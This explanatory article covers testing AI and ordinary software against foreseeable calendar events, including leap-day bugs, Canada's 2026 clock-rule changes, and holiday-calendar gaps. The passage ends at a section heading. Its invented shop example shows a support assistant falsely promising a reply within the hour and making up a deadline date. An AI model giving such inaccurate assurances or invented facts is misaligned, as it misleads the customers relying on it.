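# Testing deployed AI on holidays, clock changes and other foreseeable dates

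## What calendar-driven shifts are and why they still cause failures

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Developers usually test an AI system, whether it forecasts demand, classifies items or writes text, on a sample of past cases and expect it to do about as well later. If later cases stop resembling the sample, the test result no longer predicts performance well.

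In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the link from each input to its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images differ in contrast and brightness, but the model should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian.

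The correct answer can also change while the input stays the same. Suppose a customer asks a shop "if I order today, when will it arrive?" on 10 October and again on 24 December. The correct answer might be two days in October and five at Christmas. This is concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not.

Which of these a change counts as depends partly on what the system receives. If the shop's software receives today's date along with the question, the December question becomes a different input from the October one. That sometimes solves the problem, but often it replaces it with another, because the software now has an input it has rarely or never received before.

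A calendar-driven shift is a change in a system's inputs, correct answers, clock or surroundings that happens on a date known in advance. This definition is broader than the statistical definitions of shift because it also includes events such as the night when a computer's clock repeats an hour and the week when half the office is away.

### Four kinds of date

| Kind | Examples | What makes it awkward |
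|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 31 December, a company's fiscal year-end | The date repeats every year but the weekday changes, and fiscal years end at different times in different organisations |
| Moving | Lunar New Year, Ramadan, Easter | Last year's date is wrong for this year: Lunar New Year fell on 17 February in 2026 and falls on 6 February in 2027 |
| Rare | 29 February | Four years usually pass between one occurrence and the next |
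| Subject to late rule changes | Clock changes | A government can cancel or move the event a few months ahead |

Late rule changes, such as western Canada's in 2026, are the least familiar of these. Most computers get their rules for converting universal time to local time from the time zone database, a public file that volunteers maintain and IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, distributes. A February 2026 message on IANA's mailing list included a request that governments announce changes well in advance (IANA, 2026). New releases of the database follow no fixed schedule.

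British Columbia's move to permanent time, seven hours behind universal time, took legal effect on 9 March. The change reached IANA's time zone database on 22 April, in *2026b release of tz code and data available* (2026). Even then, the maintainers had to enter a false start date of 1 November because CLDR, a collection of regional date and language conventions that much other software depends on, could not handle the real one. Alberta's change took legal effect on 18 June and reached the database on 8 July. That July release (IANA, 2026) listed the Northwest Territories as a likely change that was not yet official, and did not mention Manitoba or Ontario. The Northwest Territories, Manitoba and part of Ontario all skipped the autumn clock change on 1 November, according to NetNewsLedger's *Western Canada wakes to new permanent time zones as clock changes end* (2026).

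A team that planned its 1 November test in May, using the database as it stood then, would have picked the right day but expected the wrong result for most of the region. The Canadian Press' *B.C.'s new time zone could cause confusion, from calendars to medical appointments* (2026) reports that information technology experts warned of missed surgeries, late deliveries and muddled meetings.

### Five routes from the calendar into a system

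**Date arithmetic.** Programs often add and subtract dates, and the obvious method fails on a few days. Microsoft gives the example of finding the date a year from 1 January 2020, which most people do by adding one to the year and keeping the day. The same method turns 29 February 2020 into 29 February 2021, a day that does not exist. The equivalent line in C and C++ runs without an error, as Microsoft warns elsewhere, so the bad date can reach other parts of the program. Leap days are only part of the problem. *It's About Time*, a study of 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python projects, found that mistakes about time zones were the largest cause. Most of the repairs took a few lines, so the difficulty of fixing these bugs does not explain why they survive.

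**Changed behaviour or demand.** People buy, travel, write and use electricity differently around certain dates. In *Tis the Season...to be Bayesian!*, an article on forecasting at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, Marthaler separates seasons, which last weeks or months, from holidays, whose effects are local in time. Those local effects can still last more than a day, and they can fall before, on or after the date itself. Many shops sell more throughout the month before Christmas, a brunch restaurant gets its spike on Easter Sunday, and sales of big televisions drop after the Super Bowl. A test of the holiday alone can therefore miss most of the effect, so testers score an event window, the days around a calendar event, separately from the rest.

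Some calendar-driven shifts are changes in rules. When a new tax year brings new thresholds, the correct answer to a tax question can change overnight. Language models may get such questions wrong because much of their knowledge comes from text written before the change. Telling them the date may not help much. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the map of local government. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, ten of twelve models gave answers based only on the old map at least 68% of the time, even when their instructions included the current date.

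Most deployed systems depend on people to review doubtful cases, take over difficult conversations and restart data feeds that stop. Fewer of these people work on public holidays, so even if the system's outputs are as good as usual, the bad ones do more harm because nobody catches them until the office reopens.

**The date in the prompt.** A language model has no built-in clock, so many providers and chat templates (the fixed text placed around a conversation) insert today's date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. The prompt therefore changes every day without anyone editing it, and users generally cannot see the date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that accuracy varies with that date even on questions unrelated to dates. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) treats the date as a hidden variable in evaluation.

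### One shop in late December

An invented case shows how these routes combine. An online shop that sells toys and kitchenware runs a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant sorts incoming messages, looks up orders, works out deadlines and passes hard cases to staff. The shop tested it in September on August's messages, and it did well.

By 18 December, people are asking for different things, which is an example of changed demand. In August they mostly asked about refunds and missing parts. Now they write "needs to be there by Thursday, it's for my nephew". The sorting step has few examples of such messages, so it files many of them under general enquiries, where they wait a day.

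The support team goes home at noon on 24 December, and nobody opens the human queue until the 27th. The assistant keeps transferring angry customers to that queue, as its designers intended, and tells each of them that a colleague will reply within the hour.

Returns begin on 26 December. The shop has extended its usual 30-day return period for gifts to the end of January, and the marketing team announced this on the website three weeks ago. The assistant uses a copy of the policy that an engineer loaded in November, so it turns away people who are entitled to a refund. A drift alarm, an automatic warning that live inputs or results no longer resemble a reference period, would have had a fair chance of catching the nephew messages on the 18th. If it monitored only inputs, nothing here would trigger it, because these customers' messages look just like those from September.

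On 30 December a customer buys a mixer with a two-month trial. The code adds two to the month, rolls the year over correctly, and gets 30 February. The deadline lookup fails, so the assistant makes up a date.

The last fault occurs on New Year's Eve. The shop's server runs on universal time and writes the date into the prompt from its own clock. Under Vancouver's new permanent time, the server reaches midnight at five in the afternoon local time, and the date in the prompt changes to 1 January. If a customer writes at six to ask about an offer that ends on 31 December, the assistant replies that it ended yesterday.

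### Why knowing the date is not enough

Everyone at the shop knew when Christmas was, but they ran their test in September. Most tests take place on similarly ordinary days, with no holiday, clock change, deadline or seasonal peak relevant to the system. *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug*, by a Microsoft engineer, describes how this lets bugs go unnoticed. An ordinary bug usually comes to light within days, weeks or at most months of release, because people use the product and complain. Code with a leap-year bug passes its tests, ships, and works properly for years. Other teams build on the code or copy it, and the original developer may leave. Then on 29 February several services break at once, and nobody can find a person who knows why. The Swedish grocery chain ICA may have been in a similar position on 29 February 2024, when, according to the *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs*, its payment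 terminals stopped taking cards.

The same article also describes a less dramatic outcome that ought to worry testers more. Sometimes the faulty code does not run on the leap day, so nothing fails, and the bug remains for four more years while people grow more confident in the program.

AI systems inherit this problem and add a shortage of examples. Most holidays come once a year, so even a company with five years of records has five Christmases, and they were probably not much alike. Forecasting tools handle thin evidence with deliberate caution. Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool, adds a holiday term to its forecast:

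h(t) = Σ κᵢ · 1(t ∈ Dᵢ)

Prophet adds an amount κᵢ to its forecast only on the dates Dᵢ that belong to holiday i. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) explains that the tool starts by assuming κᵢ follows a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps the estimated effect small unless the data strongly favour a larger one. In the simplest version of the calculation, if the bell curve is as wide as the random variation in a single holiday, one past Christmas moves the estimate halfway from zero to the observed effect, and four move it four-fifths of the way. This caution is reasonable because one freak year could otherwise distort the next year's forecast, but it also means that a system with a short history will tend to underestimate holiday effects.

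Newer forecasting models that come pretrained on many datasets have the same problem. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, gave four such models up to 8,192 hours of history, the maximum for one of them. This is about 341 days, so the history for a Christmas Day forecast did not include the previous Christmas Day. Without separate holiday information, errors were roughly three or four times as large on holidays as on other days. The average error over all days was still less than 10% above the non-holiday average, so the overall average gave little sign of the problem.

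A holiday calendar helps a model only if it includes the holidays that affect the data. Marthaler fitted a model with an American holiday calendar to Google searches for "fireworks" and found an apparent Halloween effect. The spike came from Guy Fawkes Day, 5 November, when the British let off fireworks. Because the calendar lacked that date, the model attributed the spike to Halloween, the nearest holiday on the calendar. The forecast still fitted well, so checking its accuracy alone would not have exposed the mistake.

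These shifts also cause failures because responsibility is divided. At the invented shop, marketing wrote the returns policy, a manager drew up the rota, engineers maintained the code and an outside provider supplied the model, but nobody was responsible for checking how these would work together on 26 December. Real organisations seem to have the same problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents practitioners' views gathered for the US standards agency NIST. Its open questions include who should monitor a system, who should repair it, and whether events or elapsed time should set the schedule. It also notes that tests before release mostly happen in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world dynamics.

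Missing a holiday is still a different kind of failure from missing a pandemic. Marthaler also fitted a model to four years of searches for "chocolate" and used it to predict the fifth. The model predicted the peaks near Thanksgiving, Christmas and Valentine's Day but completely missed a rise around March 2020, which Marthaler tentatively attributes to people staying at home during Covid-19. Nobody in 2019 could have known to include that week in a test plan. A team can prepare for such shocks by watching the live system closely and keeping a fallback ready, but it cannot rehearse the particular event.

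Testers can rehearse a date such as Christmas in two ways. A backtest replays past dates and gives the system only what people knew at each moment, as Marthaler did with the fifth year of searches. For dates that have not happened yet, or that left no usable records, testers can use a shifted clock, a test set-up in which the clocks the system reads show another date, such as 29 February 2028. Both methods also need a control date, an ordinary date that testers put through the same procedure to learn how much the results normally vary. Given what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found about prompts, a tester who skips the control date could easily blame Christmas for a drop in accuracy that would have appeared on an ordinary date too.

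## Documented failures and the test each one lacked

The best-documented calendar failures come from date arithmetic. They stop a machine on a memorable day, and a programmer can often identify the faulty line of code afterwards. Failures that follow a change in the rules are harder to diagnose, as owners of smart clocks in western Canada found in November 2026.

### Leap days

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had a serious outage on 29 February 2012. Part of its software set the expiry date of one-year security certificates by adding one to the year. This gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist, so the software could not create the certificates and new virtual machines could not start. Azure ran on universal time, so its leap day began at 4 p.m. on 28 February on the US Pacific coast. An automated test that set the clock to 29 February, created a certificate and checked its expiry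 date would have caught the fault.

Four years later Microsoft (2016) published a fix for this kind of code. After adding one to the year, the program checks whether the new date exists and, if it doesn't, moves back to 28 February. Without this check, the addition makes one common Windows function fail, while standard C++ and JavaScript produce 1 March without reporting an error. If a shop sells a one-year guarantee on leap day, one of its programs may therefore end the guarantee on 28 February and another on 1 March. Neither program crashes, so a test that only checks for crashes will pass both.

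Developers were still making this mistake in 2024, despite the publicity. On 29 February 2024, Phoenix, a toolkit for building websites, tried to create a certificate that would expire on 29 February 2025, which does not exist. Teller, which sells financial software, also had a leap-year fault in its certificate code that day, and new customers could not download a certificate they needed. The *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* includes both cases.

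Two of the three entries that the list's compiler ranks highest involve payment terminals. One is the failure at the Swedish grocer ICA, and the other affected self-service fuel pumps in New Zealand, at Allied Petroleum, Gull, Z Energy, Waitomo and BP stations. John Scott, chief executive of the terminal supplier Invenco, confirmed a leap-year glitch in the software, and the company then sent a corrected version to its terminals worldwide. In his confirmation, Scott did not identify the faulty calculation, but the missing test was clearly a complete purchase on a real terminal with its clock set to 29 February. The leap day began twelve hours earlier in New Zealand than in Sweden, which would have given a Swedish team that saw the news time to test its own terminals, though the two failures may have had only the date in common.

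In parts of Japan, computer systems that issue driving licences had trouble on the same day. The list gives no cause, but a licence needs an expiry date some years ahead, so the mistake that stopped Azure is an obvious possibility. A rehearsal in which a clerk issued one licence of each type, dated 29 February, would probably have exposed the fault, whatever it was.

A post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, describes a leap-day bug in a marriage certificate application in China, where women must be at least 20 to marry and men at least 22. The program apparently checked ages by subtracting 20 or 22 from the current year and keeping the month and day. On 29 February 2024, this produced a valid date for women, 29 February 2004, but a nonexistent one for men, 29 February 2002. A test with the clock set to 29 February would have caught the bug only if it included a male applicant.

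Street lights in Paris went off at midnight as the leap day began, and restoring them by hand took several hours. Cielis, which operates the lights, blamed a programming fault linked to the date. Simulating the lighting schedule from 28 February to 1 March is an easy test that could have been run the previous autumn.

When a Citrix video service crashed that day, the suggested workaround was to set the computer's calendar forward to 1 March, which could cause problems elsewhere. Players of several video games had to take their devices offline and change the date, or wait until the next day.

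### Faults that wait for day 366

A program that handles 29 February correctly may still fail on 31 December, the 366th day of a leap year, because programmers sometimes allow for only 365. Microsoft gives the example of a table with 365 slots, one for each day of the year. On day 366, a C# program stops with an error, while a JavaScript program adds another slot. Unless the programmer has switched on a safety check, a C program writes the value into memory that may belong to something else, which can do negligible or considerable damage.

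At midnight on 31 December 1996, process control systems shut down at aluminium smelters in New Zealand and Tasmania. With nothing regulating the temperature of the molten metal, the equipment suffered millions of dollars' worth of damage. Microsoft's Zune music player had a similar weakness. Its code had a separate branch for leap years, and Microsoft concludes that nobody had tested it. Both systems needed a test that ran through the whole of 31 December in a leap year, including the midnights at either end. Microsoft advises teams to watch live systems from 30 December to 1 January and from 28 February to 1 March.

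Other faults of this type give a wrong result without stopping the software. A company that wants a year's sales may ask its database for the last 365 days. On 1 January 2025 that period starts on 2 January 2024, because 2024 had 366 days, and the total leaves out New Year's Day. Microsoft notes that a missing day matters less on an office dashboard than in a company's financial report.

The same arithmetic could cause errors in a forecasting model. Suppose one of the model's inputs is the number of sales 365 days earlier. For Christmas Day 2024, that input would have been the figure for 26 December 2023. The program still runs, but the forecast is poor, and the team probably decides that Christmas is hard to predict. To catch the error, a tester has to compare the date each input came from with the date the designer meant.

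### Who dropped the clock change, and when

British Columbia went first. *Adopting permanent daylight saving time* (Province of British Columbia, 2026), a news release of 2 March 2026, announced that the clock change on 8 March would be the last. People and businesses would have eight months to prepare for 1 November, when clocks had been due to go back. The law dated from 2019, but the province had held it back to coordinate with neighbouring US states.

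Alberta announced in April that it would also stop changing its clocks, although Albertans had narrowly voted in 2021 to keep doing so. CP24's *N.W.T to follow Alberta in ditching clock changes* (2026) and Cabin Radio's *NWT moves immediately to follow Alberta in scrapping time change* report that the Northwest Territories followed immediately.

Manitoba was the hardest to predict. In May its government was asking residents what they wanted, in a survey open until 31 August. IANA's *Manitoba DST survey underway* (2026), a post on the time zone database's mailing list, pointed out that the legislature would not sit until late September and concluded that clocks would probably go back on 1 November as usual. The prediction was careful but wrong. On 17 September the premier, Wab Kinew, announced that Manitoba would stay on daylight time all year (Bickis, *Manitoba ends twice-yearly clock changes,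 going all year round on daylight time*, 2026). He signed the proclamation eight days later (The Canadian Press, *Manitoba premier says time changes are officially over with proclamation signing*, 2026).

| Place | Announcement in 2026 | Legal effect | Notice before 1 November | Permanent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 2 March | 9 March | 244 days | 7 hours behind universal time |
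| Alberta | About 20 April | 18 June | About 195 days | 6 hours behind |
| Northwest Territories | 20 April | 21 August | 195 days | 6 hours behind |
| Manitoba | 17 September | 31 October | 45 days | 5 hours behind |

Alberta's legal date comes from a message on the IANA mailing list (IANA, 2026), and the other three come from *Ubuntu refreshes time zone data for Canadian clock changes* (Sneddon, 2026). Part of Ontario also left its clocks unchanged. Clock rules vary within British Columbia too, so a test plan needs the names of towns. At the time of the March announcement, Dawson Creek already kept the same time all year, while Cranbrook still changed its clocks along with the mountain time zone.

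No clocks changed on any of the legal dates. In July, devices with the old and new rules would both have shown the right time in Vancouver, so an engineer who checked only the displayed time would have found nothing wrong. The two sets of rules first gave different times in the early hours of 1 November.

Earlier, in the spring, some iPhones in Canada did have random time zone jumps, clock glitches and calendars that fell out of sync. A few in British Columbia switched to Edmonton time and back. Apple released an update in May. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Sends Overnight Time Zone Fix to Canadian iPhones. Here’s Why* (2026) attributes the problems to the new laws, but that is the website's explanation, and it does not identify which part of the phone's software was at fault.

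### The calendar went wrong before the clock

Software that handles future dates had the wrong times months before 1 November. Google's help page *Fix Calendar events for Canadian daylight saving time* gives the example of Team A, which booked a room in May for nine o'clock on 4 November. After the rules changed, the booking appeared at ten.

The extra hour is easy to reproduce for Vancouver. Under the old rules, Vancouver would have been eight hours behind universal time in November, so a computer that stores bookings in universal time would record a nine o'clock meeting as 17:00. Under the new rules, Vancouver is seven hours behind, so the same booking appears at ten. In Google's example, Team A's meeting has shifted in this way, and Team B books the room for nine under the new rules. When somebody moves Team A's meeting back to its proper time, the room's calendar may decline it.

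Google planned to correct most of these events automatically during October, but the repair did not cover recurring events with a future exception, such as a single meeting in another room. Guests also had to accept their invitations again. Organisers could correct the remaining events with one click, but only on the web version, and applying the correction to a whole series could remove attachments or changes to the guest list. A useful test would have included a single event, a plain weekly meeting, a weekly meeting with one exception and an invitation from Microsoft Outlook. The tester would have created all four under the old rules, installed the new rules, run the repair, and checked the times, guests and rooms.

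Customers of Calendly, an appointment-booking service, found a similar fault before the date arrived. In Calendly Community's *Calendly incorrectly schedules British Columbia appointments after November 1 2026* (2026), one user warned on 1 October that Manitoba would also need a new option, and another reported ten days later that one part of the product had the right time and another the wrong time. Anyone could have tested for this in May by booking a Vancouver appointment for 4 November and reading the confirmation.

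Notified, which distributes press releases, had not finished adding the new zones and gave its clients a conversion table instead. Its *Upcoming Canadian Time Zone Changes* (2026) tells them to schedule in Toronto time, entering noon for ten in the morning in British Columbia. That two-hour difference applies while Toronto is on standard time, but it will grow to three when Toronto's clocks go forward, which is due on 14 March 2027. If clients are still using the table then, their announcements will go out an hour early. A workaround for a calendar fault needs an expiry date, and that date needs to be tested too.

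### What Google had warned of in October

Besides the calendar problem, Google warned about phones. On 22 October, Schoon's *Google explains how to fix time zones on Android* (2026) covered its advice for Android users in Canada. The next day, MobileSyrup's *Your phone could show the wrong time thanks to DST changes* (2026) warned that phones might show the wrong time on or after 1 November. Old phones and those with outdated software were at risk because they would still turn the clock back by an hour. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta’s new time system (ABT)* warned that some older phones, watches, televisions, vehicle systems and appliances might need adjusting by hand.

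Google knew the date, the places and the likely error at least ten days in advance. Its calendar help page lists Alberta, British Columbia, Manitoba and the Northwest Territories, but does not mention smart displays or thermostats.

### The Nest and Lenovo failures

On Sunday 1 November, some clocks in western Canada wrongly went back an hour. Mehta (2026) described the problem the next day in *Some older Google Home smart clocks can't tell the correct time*. It affected two Lenovo bedside devices that use Google's software, the Smart Clock and the Smart Clock Essential. Owners in Alberta, British Columbia and Manitoba reported the error, and a factory reset did not help.

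Google's own Nest products had the same trouble. On 3 November, *Smart homes are in disarray after daylight saving time baffles Google Nest* (McNeal, 2026) collected reports about Nest Hubs, which are small home screens, and Nest Learning Thermostats. If a clock shows six when the time is seven, an alarm set for seven rings at eight. Several people said they were late for work, and others said they woke up cold because the heating had followed the wrong hour.

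Google told Android Authority that the fault affected a small subset of devices in certain provinces. By 6 November, its Nest account on Reddit had announced that the problem with timers and alarms was over, and some Lenovo owners said their clocks were right again. Keverenge (2026), in *Google fixes daylight saving time bug*, suggests that Google made the repair on its servers, since devices recovered without their owners doing anything. That is a reasonable guess, but Google has not explained the repair or what caused the fault.

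The best clue to the cause is Mehta's report that the Lenovo Essential's display showed the wrong time while Google Assistant, the clock's voice software, gave the right time when owners asked aloud. Some owners corrected the display by giving the device a home address in another region. Both facts would make sense if the display and the assistant used separate copies of the time zone rules and only the assistant's copy was up to date.

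Separate copies of the time zone rules are fairly common. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has the standard time zone database, but Sneddon explains that some programs on it take their rules from ICU, a software library for regional conventions. Recent versions of Ubuntu put the ICU rules in their own package, so an engineer who updates one package and checks one program may leave other programs with outdated rules.

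The address trick could also cause the next fault. A Vancouver owner who chose Denver would have the right time all winter, because Denver is seven hours behind universal time then. When Denver's clocks go forward in March, the bedside clock would also go forward and show the wrong time.

A simple test would have caught all this. For each model still in use, a tester sets the location to Vancouver, Edmonton, Yellowknife and Winnipeg in turn, runs the clock through 2 a.m. on 1 November, and checks the display, an alarm and a heating schedule. Asking the assistant for the time would not have been enough, because it gave the correct time. Toronto belongs in the test as well, because its clocks do go back and a hasty repair might prevent that change everywhere.

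Comparing Vancouver with Whitehorse, Yukon, would help to find the cause. Yukon has kept daylight time all year since 2020, and Vancouver now keeps the same time. If a device shows the right time for Whitehorse but the wrong time for Vancouver, its time zone rules were probably last updated after Yukon's change and before Vancouver's.

According to Mehta, smart displays had already shown the wrong time in 2022, when Jordan adopted permanent summer time, and in 2023, after Mexico gave up daylight saving. Those repairs took months, so five days was an improvement. A test written after the Jordanian failure, with the place and date as settings, would have needed only new settings for Canada.

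### Learned models and plain software

Almost all of these failures happened in ordinary software, where programmers wrote the rules for handling dates. The exception is ChatGPT 3.5, a language model. The *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* reports that the model's answer to whether 29 February 2024 was a valid date varied with the wording of the question, and that at least one developer's application failed as a result.

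That model is long out of date, and the case is weak evidence of how well current ones handle calendar dates. But anyone can still make the same design mistake of using a language model for a job that a few lines of ordinary code do reliably. A test would include about twenty phrasings of the question, covering 29 February in 2024 and 2000 (leap years) and in 2025 and 1900 (not leap years), plus a few control dates.

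Plain software can also pass its faults to a learned model. Some vehicles detect what is around them with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Some older lidar units from the Chinese company Hesai had a leap-day bug, which the company corrected with new firmware. A driving model that took data from a faulty unit might itself have been working as intended. The Canadian bookings pose the same risk for an AI agent that arranges meetings. If the calendar shows ten o'clock for a meeting that people agreed to hold at nine, the agent will tell everyone ten, and testing the agent on its own will not reveal the error. The tester has to connect it to a real calendar that contains bookings made before the rule change.

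### What incident lists leave out

One engineer compiled the leap-day list, partly from examples readers sent in, and ranked the failures by personal judgment of how serious each was. Some entries rest on a company's own statement or on published code, and others on a single social media post. The engineer reports independently checking two minor faults: a Best Buy payment form that would not accept cards expiring that month, and an error in Apple's weather app.

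The list was last updated on the evening of 1 March 2024, so it could not include anything that broke on 31 December that year, or any error in annual totals that an accountant noticed in the summer.

Some entries may have nothing to do with the leap day. The city of Zürich paid its employees twice for February, which the compiler would have ranked among the most serious failures if the cause had been clear. But payday was 26 February, before the leap day, and the explanation changed from a bank's processing to software used by the telecoms company Swisscom. Cloudflare, an internet services company, had billing problems on 29 February, and a hospital in Queensland lost its telephones. The compiler lists all three as unconfirmed.

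Coincidences like these are bound to happen. Suppose 1,000 services each have six bad days a year, scattered at random. About 16 of them will have a bad day on any given date, and if that date is 29 February, people will blame the leap year. Counting failures on 28 February and 1 March would give some idea of how many to expect by chance, but if date faults caused some of those failures too, the comparison would understate the leap year's effect.

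News reports are quicker than volunteers' lists but can rest on just as little evidence. After Europe's clocks went back on 25 October 2026, some Apple Watches apparently kept showing summer time on the dimmed always-on screen, though the time was right once the wearer activated it. MacRumors' *Apple Watch Users in Europe Report Daylight Saving Glitch* (2026) bases this on five people in a forum thread. That is poor evidence of how many watches went wrong, but the fault looks a lot like Lenovo's, with two displays of the time that disagree, and is worth adding to a test.

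The Nest failures have the same problem on a larger scale. McNeal refers to a large number of reports and Google to a small subset of devices, but neither gives a figure. Both could be true, since a small share of a popular product can still be many devices. Press accounts also get details wrong. Mehta lists Yukon and Saskatchewan among the places that had recently stopped changing their clocks, but Yukon stopped in 2020, as Cabin Radio notes, and Saskatchewan stopped decades ago. A tester should take the list of places from official announcements.

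The largest gap in the list is errors that users rarely notice. On 29 February 2024, Apple's weather app gave the average rainfall over 30 days as zero for every location, then compared the day's rain with that figure. This error is on the list because someone looked closely at a number that most people would scroll past. A classifier that put 4% more messages in the wrong folder during Ramadan would be even harder to notice, because each user would see one odd result at most and have no reason to connect it with the date.

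Lists of leap-day bugs are also bound to favour date-arithmetic errors, because the people compiling them are looking for those errors. There is no equivalent list for shops that lose customers at Christmas because nobody is reading the support queue, so the shortage of public cases is no evidence that such failures are rare. A company's own records are a better place to look. Refunds, complaints and manual corrections, sorted by date over several years, may show a pattern that nobody reported as an incident.

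### Incidents, routes and missing tests

Where the cause is unknown, the test in the table is one that would have exposed the failure without explaining it.

| Incident | Route | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelters, 31 December 1996 | Date arithmetic | Run the control system through day 366, including both midnights |
| Azure, 29 February 2012 | Date arithmetic | Create a certificate on the leap day and check its expiry date |
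| New Zealand fuel pumps, 29 February 2024 | Date arithmetic; exact calculation unknown | Complete a purchase on a real terminal with the clock at the leap day |
| Japanese driving licences, 29 February 2024 | Probably date arithmetic; cause unknown | Issue one licence of each type on the leap day |
| Chinese marriage certificates, 29 February 2024 | Date arithmetic; one forum post | Check both legal ages on the leap day |
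| Paris street lights, 29 February 2024 | Date arithmetic | Run the lighting schedule from 28 February to 1 March |
| ChatGPT 3.5, 2024 | Date arithmetic in a learned model | Ask about real and impossible dates in many different wordings |
| Google Calendar bookings, for dates from 1 November 2026 | Changed rules | Make bookings under the old rules, install the new ones, then check times and rooms |
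| Nest and Lenovo devices, 1 November 2026 | Changed rules; exact cause unknown | Run each model through 1 November in every affected place, and check the display and alarms as well as the spoken time |

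## Choosing which dates to test

A test calendar lists the dates on which a particular system might go wrong, the correct result for each, and the person who will check it. A team can rehearse a leap day or a cancelled clock change only if somebody has added it to the calendar early enough.

### Building the calendar

Choosing dates starts with listing where the customers, staff, servers and suppliers are. They may be in four different countries, and all four sets of holidays can matter. A Toronto bank with a call centre in Manila needs to test Philippine holidays as well as Canadian ones. Listing countries is often not specific enough, because clock rules can differ between towns and school terms between districts.

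For each place, the team collects public holidays, school terms, tax and fiscal dates, market closures, sales events and clock changes. It then adds the company's own dates, such as the end of a returns offer or an afternoon when support staff leave early. No public source lists these dates, and they are easy to forget.

Each entry also needs an event window. *ARIMA_PLUS* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google forecasting tool whose default windows are a reasonable start. A one-day holiday such as 4 July gets one extra day on each side, and the Thanksgiving window covers Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Users can set other widths, and a shop whose customers start worrying about Christmas parcels on 18 December should start its window then. For software that stores appointments, the window for a new clock rule starts on the day the rule is announced, as the Canadian bookings showed.

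Every entry needs an owner, preferably a person rather than a department, and a source that the owner checks again before the test. Cuba shows why. On 24 October 2026 its government cancelled the clock change due on 1 November, to reduce evening power cuts. According to Cuba.cu's *Cuba mantendrá horario de verano hasta noviembre de 2027* (2026), summer time will last until 7 November 2027, and schools and workplaces will start half an hour later until 14 March. Anyone who copies last year's calendar will have Havana's clocks going forward in March, when they will already be an hour ahead. The corrected entry might look like this:

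| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and place | Sunday 14 March 2027, Havana |
| Event | No clock change; schools and workplaces return to their usual starting times |
| Event window | 12 to 16 March |
| Correct result | Havana stays four hours behind universal time |
| Source | Government statement of 24 October 2026 |
| Owner | A named engineer |
| Check again | 1 February and 8 March |
| Last successful test | None |

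### From a government's decision to a device

The time zone database is a set of text files. They list each zone's name, such as America/Edmonton, its offsets from universal time, and the dates when those offsets changed or will change. Recurring changes follow a rule, such as the second Sunday in March at 2 a.m. A program called zic converts the text into compact files that other programs use to look up the offset for a given place and time.

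After a government announces a change, it usually has to publish a legal text. The volunteers then write and release the new rule, and the makers of operating systems, databases and programming languages copy it into their own updates. Finally, somebody has to install the update, and some programs keep using the old rules until they restart.

British Columbia's change took 51 days from announcement to database release. Alberta's took about 79, although only 20 of those came after the legal date. The maintainers chose to wait for part of that time. According to a July reply on the tz mailing list (2026), they had hoped to include the Northwest Territories too, which would have spared other software makers two releases close together, but the territory had not yet published its change.

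PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, includes its own copy of the rules. Lane (2026), in *pgsql*, updated that copy to the July release for versions back to 14. Sneddon notes that machines running Ubuntu 14.04, an old release, receive the Canadian changes only with an extended-support add-on.

The quickest way to find outdated copies is to convert the same moment to local time in every component. At noon universal time on 15 January 2027, the time in Havana is 8 a.m. under the new rule and 7 a.m. under the old one. An engineer can run that conversion in the operating system, the database and the phone app in a few minutes, without changing any clock.

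Components can agree with each other and still be wrong. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026a* (2026) corrected an error about Moldova, where clocks have gone forward at three in the morning since 2022, but the database had listed the change at two. For four years, two computers with up-to-date rules would both have given the wrong time between two and three on the morning of the change. The correct result in the calendar should come from the government's notice.

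Testers should also compare offsets rather than the label "daylight saving". IANA (2026) entered a temporary false start date for British Columbia, and when the maintainers remove it, some programs may stop labelling summer 2026 as daylight saving time. The hour will be the same, but a test that checks the label could fail.

### Holidays that software misses

Many programs get their holidays from a library, a ready-made package that returns the public holidays for a given country and year. These libraries work well for dates that follow a formula, but their mistakes tend to involve regional holidays, holidays that fall on weekends, and late decisions about holiday dates.

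Epiphany, 6 January, is a public holiday in Bavaria but not in Berlin. If a program requests German holidays without naming a state, it may get only the nationwide ones. Google's tool has a similar limit. Cheng and colleagues group its holidays by country and region and ask users for the main area their data covers, but a retailer that adds up sales from three countries has no single main area.

Substitute holidays will matter a lot in 2027, because Christmas Day is a Saturday. American federal offices will close on Friday the 24th, while England will have substitute holidays on Monday the 27th and Tuesday the 28th. New Year's Day 2028 is also a Saturday, so federal offices will close on Friday 31 December. The New York Stock Exchange stayed open when the same thing happened in 2021, because it was the last trading day of the year. A trading system that relies on a list of federal holidays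 could treat one of the busiest accounting days of the year as a day off.

Some deadlines depend on a holiday somewhere else. American income tax is normally due on 15 April, which is a Saturday in 2028. Washington, D.C., observes Emancipation Day on the following Monday, which moves the deadline for the whole country to Tuesday 18 April. Testing a tax assistant on the 17th would therefore be a day too early to cover the deadline.

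The date of a holiday that depends on a sighting of the moon can't be calculated with certainty. Eid al-Fitr, the festival at the end of Ramadan, should fall on 9 or 10 March 2027, and neighbouring countries may choose different days. The calendar needs both dates, and the owner may not learn which one applies until the evening before. Morocco also used to change its clocks for Ramadan, but IANA recorded in July that the country planned to move permanently to universal time on 20 September 2026, so last year's Moroccan entries are now wrong.

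China turns some weekend days into working days to make up for long holidays. The government announces these days separately each year, so a holiday library written before the announcement can't include them. Britain had nine days' notice of the extra bank holiday for the Queen's funeral in September 2022, so a library installed that summer would have missed it unless somebody updated the package.

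### The 53rd week

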